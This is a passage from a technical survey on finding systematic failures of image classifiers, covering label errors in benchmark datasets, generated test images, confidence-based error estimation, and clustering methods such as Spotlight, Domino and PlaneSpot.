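A tenth attribute requires one more judgement per image and adds 38 slices, two for the attribute alone and 36 that pair it with another attribute. The pairs require no extra annotation, because a program can compute them from the existing answers. The limit is the number of images. If two unrelated properties each apply to 5% of photographs, only about 25 in 10,000 will have both. Testing many slices also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer who tests all 162 slices from the first nine attributes should expect about eight apparent failures even if the system has no real ones.

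### Properties that nobody put on the form

Like schema completion, ImageNet-X covers only the properties on its list. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the list for gaps using the annotators' one-word summaries. The 20 most common words, including "close-up", "grass" and "top-view", each fitted one of the 16 factors. This is somewhat reassuring, but the annotators had just read the list of factors, and a property shared by a few hundred images would be unlikely to reach the top 20.

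Labels also cannot reveal failures on images outside the test set. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided recording Cityscapes in heavy rain or snow, which they thought required specialised methods and datasets. Even careful annotation of the Cityscapes images therefore cannot show how a system performs in those conditions.

Sometimes the camera or the car has already recorded a useful property, so no one has to annotate it. Cordts and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes and found that it scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason. The car's data included the outside temperature, so they compared cold days with warm ones. The score was 4.5 points higher than overall on cold days and 0.9 points lower on warm days. This supports their explanation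 but doesn't prove it, because temperature is only a rough guide to cloud cover.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Task labels can be wrong too, and even careful annotators differ. When two people labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images in fine detail, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% excluding areas that either marked as unclear.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets, six of which contain images. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they used confident learning to choose which ones to check. A classifier gives each image a probability for every category. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often annotators mistake one category for another, and hence how many labels are wrong. It then flags that number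 of images, starting with those whose given label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

Five crowd workers examined each flagged image, and the researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the ten datasets. They call this a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged images.

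The workers reviewed 5,440 flagged images from ImageNet's validation set and confirmed 2,916 errors, equal to 5.8% of the whole set. A majority agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of them. Another 597 showed both the labelled object and the suggested one, 293 showed neither, and the workers reached no majority on the other 598. About half of the confirmed errors therefore have no single correct replacement label.

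Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of the classifiers they compared. Wrong labels do more harm to the search for slices, because they are not spread evenly. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with a revised set and found the original labels least accurate on the same factors that gave classifiers the most trouble. An unusual breed of dog, for example, may confuse both the annotator and the classifier. If eight labels are wrong in a slice of 80 images, a classifier that identifies all 80 correctly will appear to have an error rate of 10%. Some of the classifiers' apparent weakness on texture and subcategory may therefore come from wrong labels, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues left measuring how much to future work.

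Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked a classifier's apparent mistakes much more thoroughly. They ran a large classifier on 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which earlier researchers had recorded every acceptable label, and it disagreed with those labels 676 times. A panel of five examined these disagreements using a labelling guide, other images of the same category and web searches. In one case they recognised a city by its bridge and looked up what the city's taxis look like to decide whether a yellow car was a taxi.

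The panel decided that in 298 of the 676 cases, or 44%, the classifier was right, the answer was unclear or the label was faulty. That raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. Of the 378 real mistakes, about 40% were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In most of the 378, the classifier confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In 14%, it seemed to rely on misleading surroundings or its answer had no clear explanation, as when it reported a desktop computer on a desk that held only a monitor and a mouse.

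The review found no slice that a developer could repair. The panel counted 481 confusions between categories, and no pair accounted for more than five. Adding training images for a few categories would have removed only a small part of the errors.

Vasudevan and colleagues also found that one reviewer often noticed evidence that the other four had missed, which changed the decision. ImageNet-X used only one annotator for most images, so it lacked this safeguard. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in their own procedure. They reviewed only images on which the classifier disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that the classifier repeated. This kind of review can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. The five reviewers also wrote the paper and were not experts on animal species.

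### Letting a program choose which labels to check

Few developers can afford to have five people check every doubtful label. Several recent methods rank labels by how suspicious they look and leave a person to decide which are wrong. Detection datasets need this most, because an annotator can give a box the wrong label, draw it in the wrong place, draw one where there is no object, or miss an object.

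Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, trained a detector and looked for the boxes where its predictions differed most from the labels. They reviewed the 200 most suspicious cases in each of several public datasets. The share of real label errors ranged from 11.5% in PASCAL VOC to 47.5% in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for driving research. When they looked only for overlooked objects, the share in VOC rose to 71.5%. It reached 97% in a company's private collection of car photographs.

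These shares depend heavily on how many errors the dataset contains. Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets*, report that their method finds nearly 80% of artificially altered boxes while flagging fewer than 10% of the correct ones. If 300 of 10,000 boxes were wrong, the method would find about 240 of them but could also flag up to 970 correct boxes, in which case about four out of five warnings would be false.

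Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*. Their method, which needs no new training, cuts out the contents of each box, computes an embedding and compares the box's class label with those of the ten most similar boxes. They tried five different networks for the embeddings, had people inspect every flag, and found 1,722 errors among KITTI's 51,853 boxes. The network that found the most wrong class labels flagged 4,272 boxes, of which only 938, or 22%, contained any error. Nearly all the wrong class labels it found were in "Don't Care", the category KITTI uses for unlabelled or ambiguous regions.

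On a version of PASCAL VOC that others had already cleaned, each of five networks flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 boxes, but together they found only 63 errors. Most of the false alarms were correctly labeled objects that were partly hidden or cut off. A developer who deleted flagged images without checking them would remove many of the difficult cases that a test should contain.

The method also cannot find objects that have no box, and missing boxes may be the most common error. The earlier cleaning of VOC had added 3,215 overlooked objects, moved 53 boxes and renamed 13. A revised version of COCO, another large collection of everyday photographs, adds over 200,000 objects. Chachuła and colleagues point out that many of these are tiny, and that whether leaving them out was an error depends on what annotators were instructed to include.

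Checking a flag is usually faster than labelling from scratch. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) estimates that having a model propose labels and people check the uncertain ones takes much less work than labelling everything by hand. It bases this estimate on answer times from an earlier project. The saving disappears if the model is confident and wrong.

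### Images whose content is known in advance

A developer can also start with the labels and generate images to match. In a computer-rendered street scene, a file specifies the position of every car and the time of day, so exact labels for every pixel come with the picture. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* treats annotating such images as free. However, someone has to build the scene and decide what to vary, so the developer still needs to anticipate the failure.

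Image generators, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture, don't need such a scene. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, use one to test classifiers trained on ImageNet. They generate many pictures of one category, run the classifier on them and cluster the ones it gets wrong. A captioning model then describes each cluster in words. To test whether the description identifies a real weakness, they use it as a new prompt, generate more pictures and measure whether the classifier fails on these more often than usual. They found specific failures and misleading correlations, and present the work as a proof of concept.

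PromptAttack, from *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023), starts from a list of attributes instead. It inserts their values into prompts and looks for the prompts on which the classifier does worst. To avoid trying every combination, it uses combinatorial testing, a software-testing technique, to choose a small set of prompts that still covers, for example, every pair of values. Nine yes-or-no attributes have 512 complete combinations, but six well-chosen ones are enough to include all 144 pairs. But each prompt then fixes nine attributes at once, so it isn't immediately clear which of them caused a failure. In controlled tests, PromptAttack identified systematic errors with high accuracy, and it also found new ones in ImageNet classifiers.

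This approach suits rare slices, because a generator can produce a hundred pictures of something that appears once in 100,000 photographs. But a prompt is an inexact label, because the generator may leave out the object or draw a different one, and the mismatch is then counted as the classifier's error. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of pictures that match their prompts, and one picture in ten shows the wrong object. Its measured error rate will be about 14.5% instead of 5%. If the generator follows ordinary prompts well and unusual ones badly, every unusual slice will look like a systematic failure.

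People can remove the mismatched pictures, but this brings back some of the annotation work. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this for *ImageNet-D*, a test set of generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 60% on it. The researchers had selected pictures that other models got wrong, so the drop shows that difficult cases exist but not how common they are.

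A generated picture that matches its prompt may still differ from a photograph in ways that affect the classifier. Generated objects can be unusually tidy and central, which makes them easy to classify, or contain small distortions that no camera would produce. Adding snow to the prompt may also change the lighting and the kind of house in the background. Comparing generated scenes with and without snow removes the errors that affect all generated pictures equally, but not those that come with the word "snow". The developer still needs photographs of the slice with exact labels to find out whether the failure occurs in real use, and how often.

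## What can confidence scores and other cheap signals reveal?

Annotators and image generators must start from a list of properties. A developer without such a list can still use numbers that the system produces as it runs, or numbers calculated from its embeddings. These signals are cheap because they need no attribute labels, and most don't need task labels for the new images either.

### Four signals

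A classifier computes a raw score for every category. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of category k = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all categories

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If the street classifier gives "pedestrian" a raw score of 2.0 and "no pedestrian" 0.5, it answers "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.82. Some researchers instead use entropy, which depends on all the probabilities and is highest when they are equal.

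*Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains why such a simple number can work well. If a classifier is calibrated, its confidence equals its chance of being right, so 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. No other score would then be better for choosing which answers to reject. But many modern networks are poorly calibrated and tend to be too confident.

Loss compares the probabilities with the task label. The usual version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the right category. For the photograph above, the loss is about 0.2 if there is a pedestrian and about 1.7 if there isn't. Loss is highest for confident errors, which can't be found from confidence alone, but it requires a task label for every image. A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong, so Schubert and colleagues used it to look for label errors.

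To measure disagreement, the developer trains the same network twice from different random starting points. The share of images on which the two models give different answers serves as an estimate of the error rate. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong. If they share 50 of those errors, they disagree on 100 images, and the estimate of 10% is correct. But if they make all the same errors, they never disagree, and the estimate is zero.

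A developer with many models can also use the disagreement between them to estimate their error rates on new images without labelling those images. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern that researchers have often observed. When models' error rates on new images are a linear function of their error rates on the original ones, disagreement follows the same line. If disagreement is always 1.5 times as high on the new images as on the original ones, a model with an error rate of 6% on the original images should have one of about 9% on the new ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found this pattern across many networks and datasets but does not claim that it always holds. The developer can at least check whether the disagreement rates on the two sets of images form a line.

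The distance from the training data shows how unusual an image is. A program computes the image's embedding and measures how far it lies from the nearest training images, or from the centre of the predicted category. The model can still classify an unusual image correctly or misclassify an ordinary-looking one.

An unusual image may not even have an unusual embedding. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar categories with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped.

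| Signal | Task labels for the images being tested | How often the system fails | Which images it fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | One for every image | Yes | Yes, unless the label is wrong |
| Confidence | None, but setting a threshold takes some labelled images | An estimate | Doubtful cases, but not confident errors |
| Disagreement | None | An estimate | Images on which the models differ, but not errors they share |
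| Distance | None | Not by itself | Unusual images, whether the answer is right or wrong |

### Estimating the error rate without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled held-out images and calculate its error rate.
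2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these images with a confidence below it equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled images. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled photographs wrong, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 photographs from a new camera fall below it, the estimated error rate is 18%.

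Of the 100 labelled photographs below the threshold, perhaps only 40 are wrong and 60 are right, while another 60 errors lie above the threshold. The count is still correct because the two groups of 60 cancel out. The estimate for the new camera is accurate only if the number of right answers below the threshold still equals the number of errors above it. If reflections from wet roads caused another 70 errors, all with high confidence, the true error rate would be 25% but the estimate would still be 18%.

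Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many kinds of changed images. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of network. All three methods used probabilities that the researchers first calibrated on the original data. This version of ATC uses entropy as its score.

| New images | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | ATC |
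|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes such as newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial changes such as blur and noise | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, kinds absent from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its errors were large for kinds of animals and objects that the classifier had never seen. Its estimates are therefore least reliable for slices missing from the training data, which is where developers most need a warning.

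Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of change. For example, a hospital might start to see more X-rays with a faint shadow on the lung. If a disease has become more common, each shadow is now more likely to be a sign of it. If the hospital is examining more patients who have such shadows for other reasons, a shadow may mean the same as before. The X-rays could look identical in both cases, but the classifier's error rate would differ. Every method therefore has to assume something about the change, and unlabelled images cannot confirm the assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research still makes strong assumptions of this kind, and tries to handle a change in the population and a fault in the data at the same time.

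Newer methods combine confidence with other information. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier can be very confident while putting almost every image into a few categories. They found that accuracy was tracked more reliably by measures that also reflect how widely the answers are spread across categories. In their tests, ATC did well on some datasets but less well for certain networks on bird species and on photographs with 3D-aware changes.

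*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to help estimate a classifier's error rate. The method blends the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the blend. It then uses a threshold from labelled data to turn this agreement into an estimated error rate, much as ATC does. The average gap between estimated and true error rates was 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method, and the new method was the most accurate on only 6 of 18 datasets. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the gap to 7.32 points.

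Labeling a small random sample of new images for the task is a strong alternative to all these methods. If the true error rate is 18%, an estimate from 300 labeled images will usually fall within about four percentage points of it, whatever has changed. Methods without labels make more sense when a system runs at hundreds of sites, or when only an expensive expert can supply the right answer.

### Reviewing the least confident answers

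Reviewers can also use confidence to choose which images to check. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and 60 of those errors are among its 200 least confident answers. Reviewers who check those 200 find errors in 30% of them, compared with about 10% in a random sample. They would have to check about 600 random images to find as many errors.

The other 800 images still contain 40 errors, which the reviewers never see. These errors may all have the same cause, such as reflective clothing, but the review would not reveal it, and the 5% error rate makes the remaining answers look safe.

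*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports similar proportions from a small experiment. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Gogulapati used 1,000 other labelled images to choose an entropy threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, with 95% statistical confidence. The classifier accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. The rejected 15% therefore contained about 534 errors, three quarters of the total, but about 174 errors were still accepted. The guarantee applies only to new images from the same source and to the average over all accepted images, so one slice could still have a much higher error rate.

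Rejecting low-confidence answers can reduce accuracy on a slice where it is already low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that this often raises average accuracy while lowering accuracy in the worst group. In the example above, if a slice of 60 images consists of the 40 confident errors and 20 correct answers that are among the 200 least confident, accuracy on the slice is 33%. Rejecting those 200 answers raises overall accuracy from 90% to 95%, but accuracy on the slice falls to zero because only the errors remain.

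One of the study's examples repeats the chest-drain problem with pleural effusion instead of a collapsed lung. The classifier may be highly confident in its errors on patients without a drain, because the feature it relies on is clearly absent. The study found that reducing the gap between groups before rejecting any answers can also reduce it afterwards.

### Which score finds the most errors?

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to plain softmax confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared 13 scores on FD-Shifts, a benchmark that covers wildlife photographs, tissue samples, house numbers and everyday objects, with changes ranging from image noise to new categories. For each score, they calculated the error rate among the answers that passed each possible confidence threshold, then averaged those rates.

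None of the more elaborate scores beat softmax confidence across the whole range. On everyday images from unfamiliar subcategories, a vision transformer's average error rate was 10.5% with softmax confidence and 15.9% with a distance score. The distance score did better mainly on images unrelated to the task. When the researchers mixed everyday photographs into a test of a house-number classifier, the error rate was 4.9% with the distance score and 5.3% with softmax confidence.

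Earlier studies often favoured distance because they tested whether a score could recognise unusual images rather than wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding may have made confidence look worse than it was. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which destroys the order among the most confident answers. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32 bits and 0.69 with 16 bits. A developer can avoid most of this loss by storing the raw scores with more precision.

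Later studies of image classifiers mostly agree. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared softmax confidence with 18 other existing scores on corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs and artistic pictures. Confidence had an average AUC between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three networks they report in most detail. For a vision transformer, distance to the nearest training images had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. In Gogulapati's experiment, confidence had an AUC of 0.923 and distance 0.822, and adding distance to confidence and entropy lowered the AUC to 0.881. He used one small network, one dataset and a very simple distance measure.

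Shin and Kim did make distance useful, with a method called CANARY. It removes from each embedding the directions in which the training images vary most, because these mainly separate the categories and confidence already reflects them. It then measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted category, and combines this distance with confidence. CANARY was at least as good as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests. It improved average AUC by less than 0.01 for each of the three networks, with the largest improvement where confidence worked worst. It cannot catch an error if the image looks typical of the wrong category in every respect. Most of the networks were several years old, so the study provides little evidence about the newest systems.

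The evidence is more mixed for other kinds of vision system:

- **CLIP.** *ViLU* (2025) used CLIP as a classifier on 13 datasets and found that scores learned from data detected errors better than simple confidence. On collections of captioned images, however, one of the learned scores did worse than simple confidence.
- **Models that answer in words.** *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on degraded photographs. The confidence they stated in words was almost useless, but the internal probabilities of their answers detected errors with an AUC of up to 0.99. In severely underexposed photographs, accuracy collapsed and neither signal changed.
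- **Detectors that accept any category name.** *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) found that their confidence depends on the size of an object as well as on how well it matches the name. A low score may therefore just mean that the object is small.
- **Medical classifiers.** *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a comparison on changed medical images in which no single score was best throughout.

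The underexposed photographs form a slice that a person could name at once, but a review of low-confidence answers would not have singled them out. Benchmark averages can also hide such cases. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that a score's overall AUC depends on the benchmark's mix of conditions, and a camera in use will encounter a different mix. Softmax confidence is a sensible default for classifiers, but a developer still needs labelled images from the intended setting to check it.

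### From a list of images to a description

All four signals score an image without describing it. If the street classifier has low confidence on 200 photographs, the cause might be darkness, rain, a dirty lens or several unrelated problems, and someone has to look through the photographs to find out.

Even when images are ranked by loss, a person has to work out what the failures have in common. The ranking could put many X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs at the top, but a radiologist would still have to notice that they show no chest drains. Slice discovery methods do part of this work by grouping similar images, and one of them, PlaneSpot, uses the classifier's confidence to help form the groups.

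## How do clustering methods group a model's errors without attribute labels?

Slice discovery methods search for groups among held-out images, because a network gets most of its training images right and its few errors there reveal little. Plumb and colleagues compare six methods and find a common design:

1. Turn each image into an embedding, using the classifier under test or a separate network such as CLIP.
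2. If the embedding is long, compress it into fewer numbers.
3. Fit groups of images that have similar content and many errors.

The k-means experiment clustered X-rays by content alone and compared error rates afterwards. This works only if the failures follow the strongest visual differences. If k-means divides X-rays by viewing direction while the classifier fails on patients without a chest drain, every cluster contains some of the failures and none stands out. Clustering only by whether each answer was wrong would put all the errors in one group. Later methods use both content and errors, and differ mainly in how much weight they give the errors.

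Most of these methods describe a group as a Gaussian, a cloud of points that thins out with distance from its centre. The mean is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance describes its spread in each direction. A Gaussian mixture model fits several clouds at once and gives each image a probability of belonging to each one.

Barlow, a method from 2021, instead uses a decision tree, which sorts images by yes-or-no questions about single numbers in the embedding, such as whether the 37th is above 0.4. When Plumb and colleagues tested Barlow on known failures, it often grouped the failing images with many that the classifier handled well, and they doubt that such trees suit the task.

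### Clustering within each class

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, clusters each class separately. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, it first compresses the embeddings with UMAP, which reduces their dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. For the street classifier, it would form one set of clusters from the photographs with pedestrians and another from those of empty streets.

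Clustering each class separately helps because training pushes the classes apart in the classifier's embedding, so clustering all images together might mostly rediscover the classes. But a property such as darkness will then appear as two groups, one in each class, and the developer has to notice the connection.

One way to include errors is to append each image's loss to its embedding as one more number and then cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who cite the GEORGE paper for this idea, found that it often misses failing slices, probably because the other numbers outweigh the loss. If two photographs' embeddings differ by 0.2 in each of 512 numbers, the squared distance between them is 512 × 0.2², or about 20.5. Losses of 0.2 and 1.7 would add 1.5², or 2.25, which is only about a tenth of the new total. If the embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, the same differences would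 add up to only 0.08, and the loss would dominate. The effect of the errors therefore depends on the length of the embedding, unless the method weights them explicitly.

### A region of high loss

Spotlight, published by d'Eon and colleagues in 2021, doesn't divide up the images at all. It places one Gaussian region in the embedding space and adjusts its position and width to make the average loss inside it as high as possible:

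average loss = Σ (weight of image × loss of image) ÷ Σ (weight of image)

Spotlight gives images near the centre of a region a high weight and distant images almost none. Without a minimum total weight, the region would shrink around the single image with the highest loss, which might be mislabelled. Spotlight therefore sets a minimum, and its developers recommend 2% of the number of images, so in a set of 1,000 the region has to cover the equivalent of at least 20 images.

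The region is round, with the same width in every direction. This makes the search much faster, but it fits long, narrow groups badly. It either cuts off the ends or takes in unrelated images at the sides.

Loss also doesn't indicate the type of error. If the classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 when one is present, the loss is 1.6, the same as if it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 for an empty street. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that Spotlight can't distinguish these errors, so one region may contain both missed pedestrians and false alarms, which probably have different causes.

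Spotlight's output omits images that fall outside the regions it finds. Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to fail on known slices of computer-drawn shapes. In the slices that Spotlight failed to recover, 13% of the images belonged to none of its regions, compared with 2% or less for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues suggest that a method should assign every image to a group, even if some groups contain few errors.

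### Content, labels and answers in one model

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, does assign every image to a group. It usually starts from CLIP embeddings, compressed to 128 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. It then fits a mixture model to the embedding, the task label and the classifier's answer together. The fit maximises this quantity:

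log-likelihood = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

- i counts the images and j the groups.
- P(Sⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to group j.
- zᵢ is the embedding of image i, and P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is the density of group j's Gaussian at that point. It is high if the image resembles the rest of the group.
- yᵢ is the task label, and P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of group j with that label.
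- ŷᵢ is the classifier's answer, and P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of group j that received that answer.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on labels and answers relative to content.

The inner sum runs over all groups because nobody knows in advance which one an image belongs to. Domino finds the best fit with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each image's probability of belonging to each group and using these probabilities to update every group's centre, spread, labels and answers.

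An image fits a group well if it looks like the group's other images, has the same label and received the same prediction from the model. Pedestrians the model missed at night therefore tend to form one group, separate from those it detected at night and from nighttime false alarms.

Suppose a clustering method must assign a photograph of a missed pedestrian to one of two groups of equal size. Group A matches the content slightly better, with a Gaussian 1.2 times as dense as group B's in each of the 128 dimensions. Group B matches the error better. Pedestrians appear in 90% of the images in both groups, but the classifier answered "no pedestrian" for 90% of group B and only 10% of group A, so the answers favour B by 9 to 1.

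The small advantages in content multiply to 1.2¹²⁸, which favors A by about 14 billion to 1. With γ = 1, the error favors B by only 9 to 1, so the photograph is assigned to A. With γ = 10, the preference for B grows to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and the combined odds favor A by only about 4 to 1. With γ = 11, the photograph is assigned to B.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering it if the images in a group seem to have nothing in common and raising it if the groups don't have high error rates. A developer can follow this advice without knowing the true slices, but has to look through the groups after every change. Plumb and colleagues tuned γ on 20 sets of drawn shapes with known failures, where Domino recovered 48% of the failing slices with γ = 5, 72% with γ = 10 and 60% with γ = 20.

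#### Choosing which groups to show

The fit also favors groups in which the classifier is always right, so Domino must then pick out the failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 25 groups and returned those in which the classifier's mix of predictions differed most from the mix of labels. If 90% of the images in a group show pedestrians but the classifier reports pedestrians in 30% of them, the difference is |0.3 − 0.9| for "pedestrian" plus |0.7 − 0.1| for "no pedestrian", or 1.2 out of a possible 2.

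This score can miss a group whose errors cancel out. If a group consists of 50 missed pedestrians and 50 false alarms, half the labels and half the answers are "pedestrian", so the difference is zero even though every answer is wrong.

Domino starts each group with images almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, which makes groups that mix errors with correct answers less likely. The matrix is a table that counts every combination of label and answer. For a yes-or-no task it has four cells: correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. At least six of Domino's 25 groups therefore begin as misses and six as false alarms. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from k-means clusters instead, the final groups mixed errors with correct answers.

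Some failures can be found from the four cells of the confusion matrix alone. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses will have no drain, so the misses already roughly match the failing slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that dividing the data into these cells worked better than Domino on slices caused by misleading correlations, though Domino did much better on rare slices.

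### A two-dimensional map with confidence

PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, compresses the image much further. Like GEORGE, it works on one class at a time and uses the classifier's own embedding. It reduces this to two numbers with scvis, a technique that biologists first used to identify cell types, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1. Each image then becomes a point with three coordinates:

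(horizontal position, vertical position, w × confidence)

Confidence here means the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so errors have low confidence. The weight w sets how far apart right and wrong answers are.

Suppose image A lies at (0.20, 0.30) on the map and has a confidence of 0.9. Image B, a near twin at (0.22, 0.31), has a confidence of 0.1. Image C, an unrelated error at (0.80, 0.70), also has a confidence of 0.1. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so for A and B with w = 0.1 it is

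√(0.02² + 0.01² + (0.1 × 0.8)²) ≈ 0.08

| Pair | w = 0.025 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: similar images, one right and one wrong | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| B and C: different images, both wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With w = 0.1, B clusters with A, which is nearly identical to it. With w = 1, B is closer to C, so it clusters with that unrelated error instead. The change happens at a weight of about 0.87. The distance between B and C doesn't depend on w, because the two have the same confidence.

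A high weight therefore produces groups that are full of errors but have little else in common. It also separates errors from similar images that the classifier got right, which can mislead a developer, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. With a weight of zero, the groups depend only on the map, and a small patch of errors can end up in a large group of correct answers. On the 20 tuning sets, PlaneSpot recovered 57% of the failing slices with w = 0, 95% with w = 0.025 and 87% with w = 0.1. Plumb and colleagues chose 0.025. The weight has a less direct effect than in the example, because a Gaussian can stretch along the confidence axis and partly compensate for a change of scale.

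PlaneSpot ranks its groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A group of 40 images with 20 errors scores 10, a group of 300 with 30 errors scores 3, and a group of 5 with 5 errors scores 5. The developer therefore sees the group of 40 first, although the smallest group has a higher error rate and the largest has more errors.

#### Why only two dimensions?

Clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, and Plumb and colleagues tested whether two were too few. On drawn shapes, two and four dimensions worked about equally well, while eight and sixteen were clearly worse. Among the methods for reducing dimensions, PCA recovered fewer failing slices than scvis on both drawings and photographs. t-SNE, which like scvis tries to keep neighbouring points close together, did about as well as scvis.

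A developer can also look at a two-dimensional map directly. Plumb and colleagues did this for an ImageNet classifier that earlier researchers had suspected of recognising tench, a freshwater fish, by the hands holding it. They found on the map that the classifier had no problem with tench in nets, and that the images it classified with low confidence showed tench underwater. They then collected 40 new photographs from the internet for each of three settings. The classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. These results are consistent with the map, but a difference of five photographs in 40 could be due to chance.

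Other maps showed failures that a Gaussian would fit badly. A frisbee classifier was weak on images without dogs or people, and these images were scattered around the map as outliers. For baseball gloves, confidence fell gradually towards a patch of photographs taken away from a baseball field, and some low-confidence images around the patch did show a field, so any boundary around such a slice is somewhat arbitrary.

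### Errors with a common cause in the training data

Two images can look alike but be misclassified for different reasons, so *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) defines a coherent slice as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason". Its method, InfEmbed, groups test images when the same training images influenced the model's predictions on them in the same way.

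The influence of a training image on a test image is the change in the test image's loss if the developer removed the training image and trained the classifier again. Retraining once for every training image would take far too long, so InfEmbed uses an approximation:

influence of training image t on test image x = g(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(x)

The gradient g lists how the loss on one image would change if each of the classifier's parameters increased slightly. The Hessian H describes how the total loss curves around the current parameters, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. A positive influence means the training image helped the classifier on the test image, and a negative influence means it hurt.

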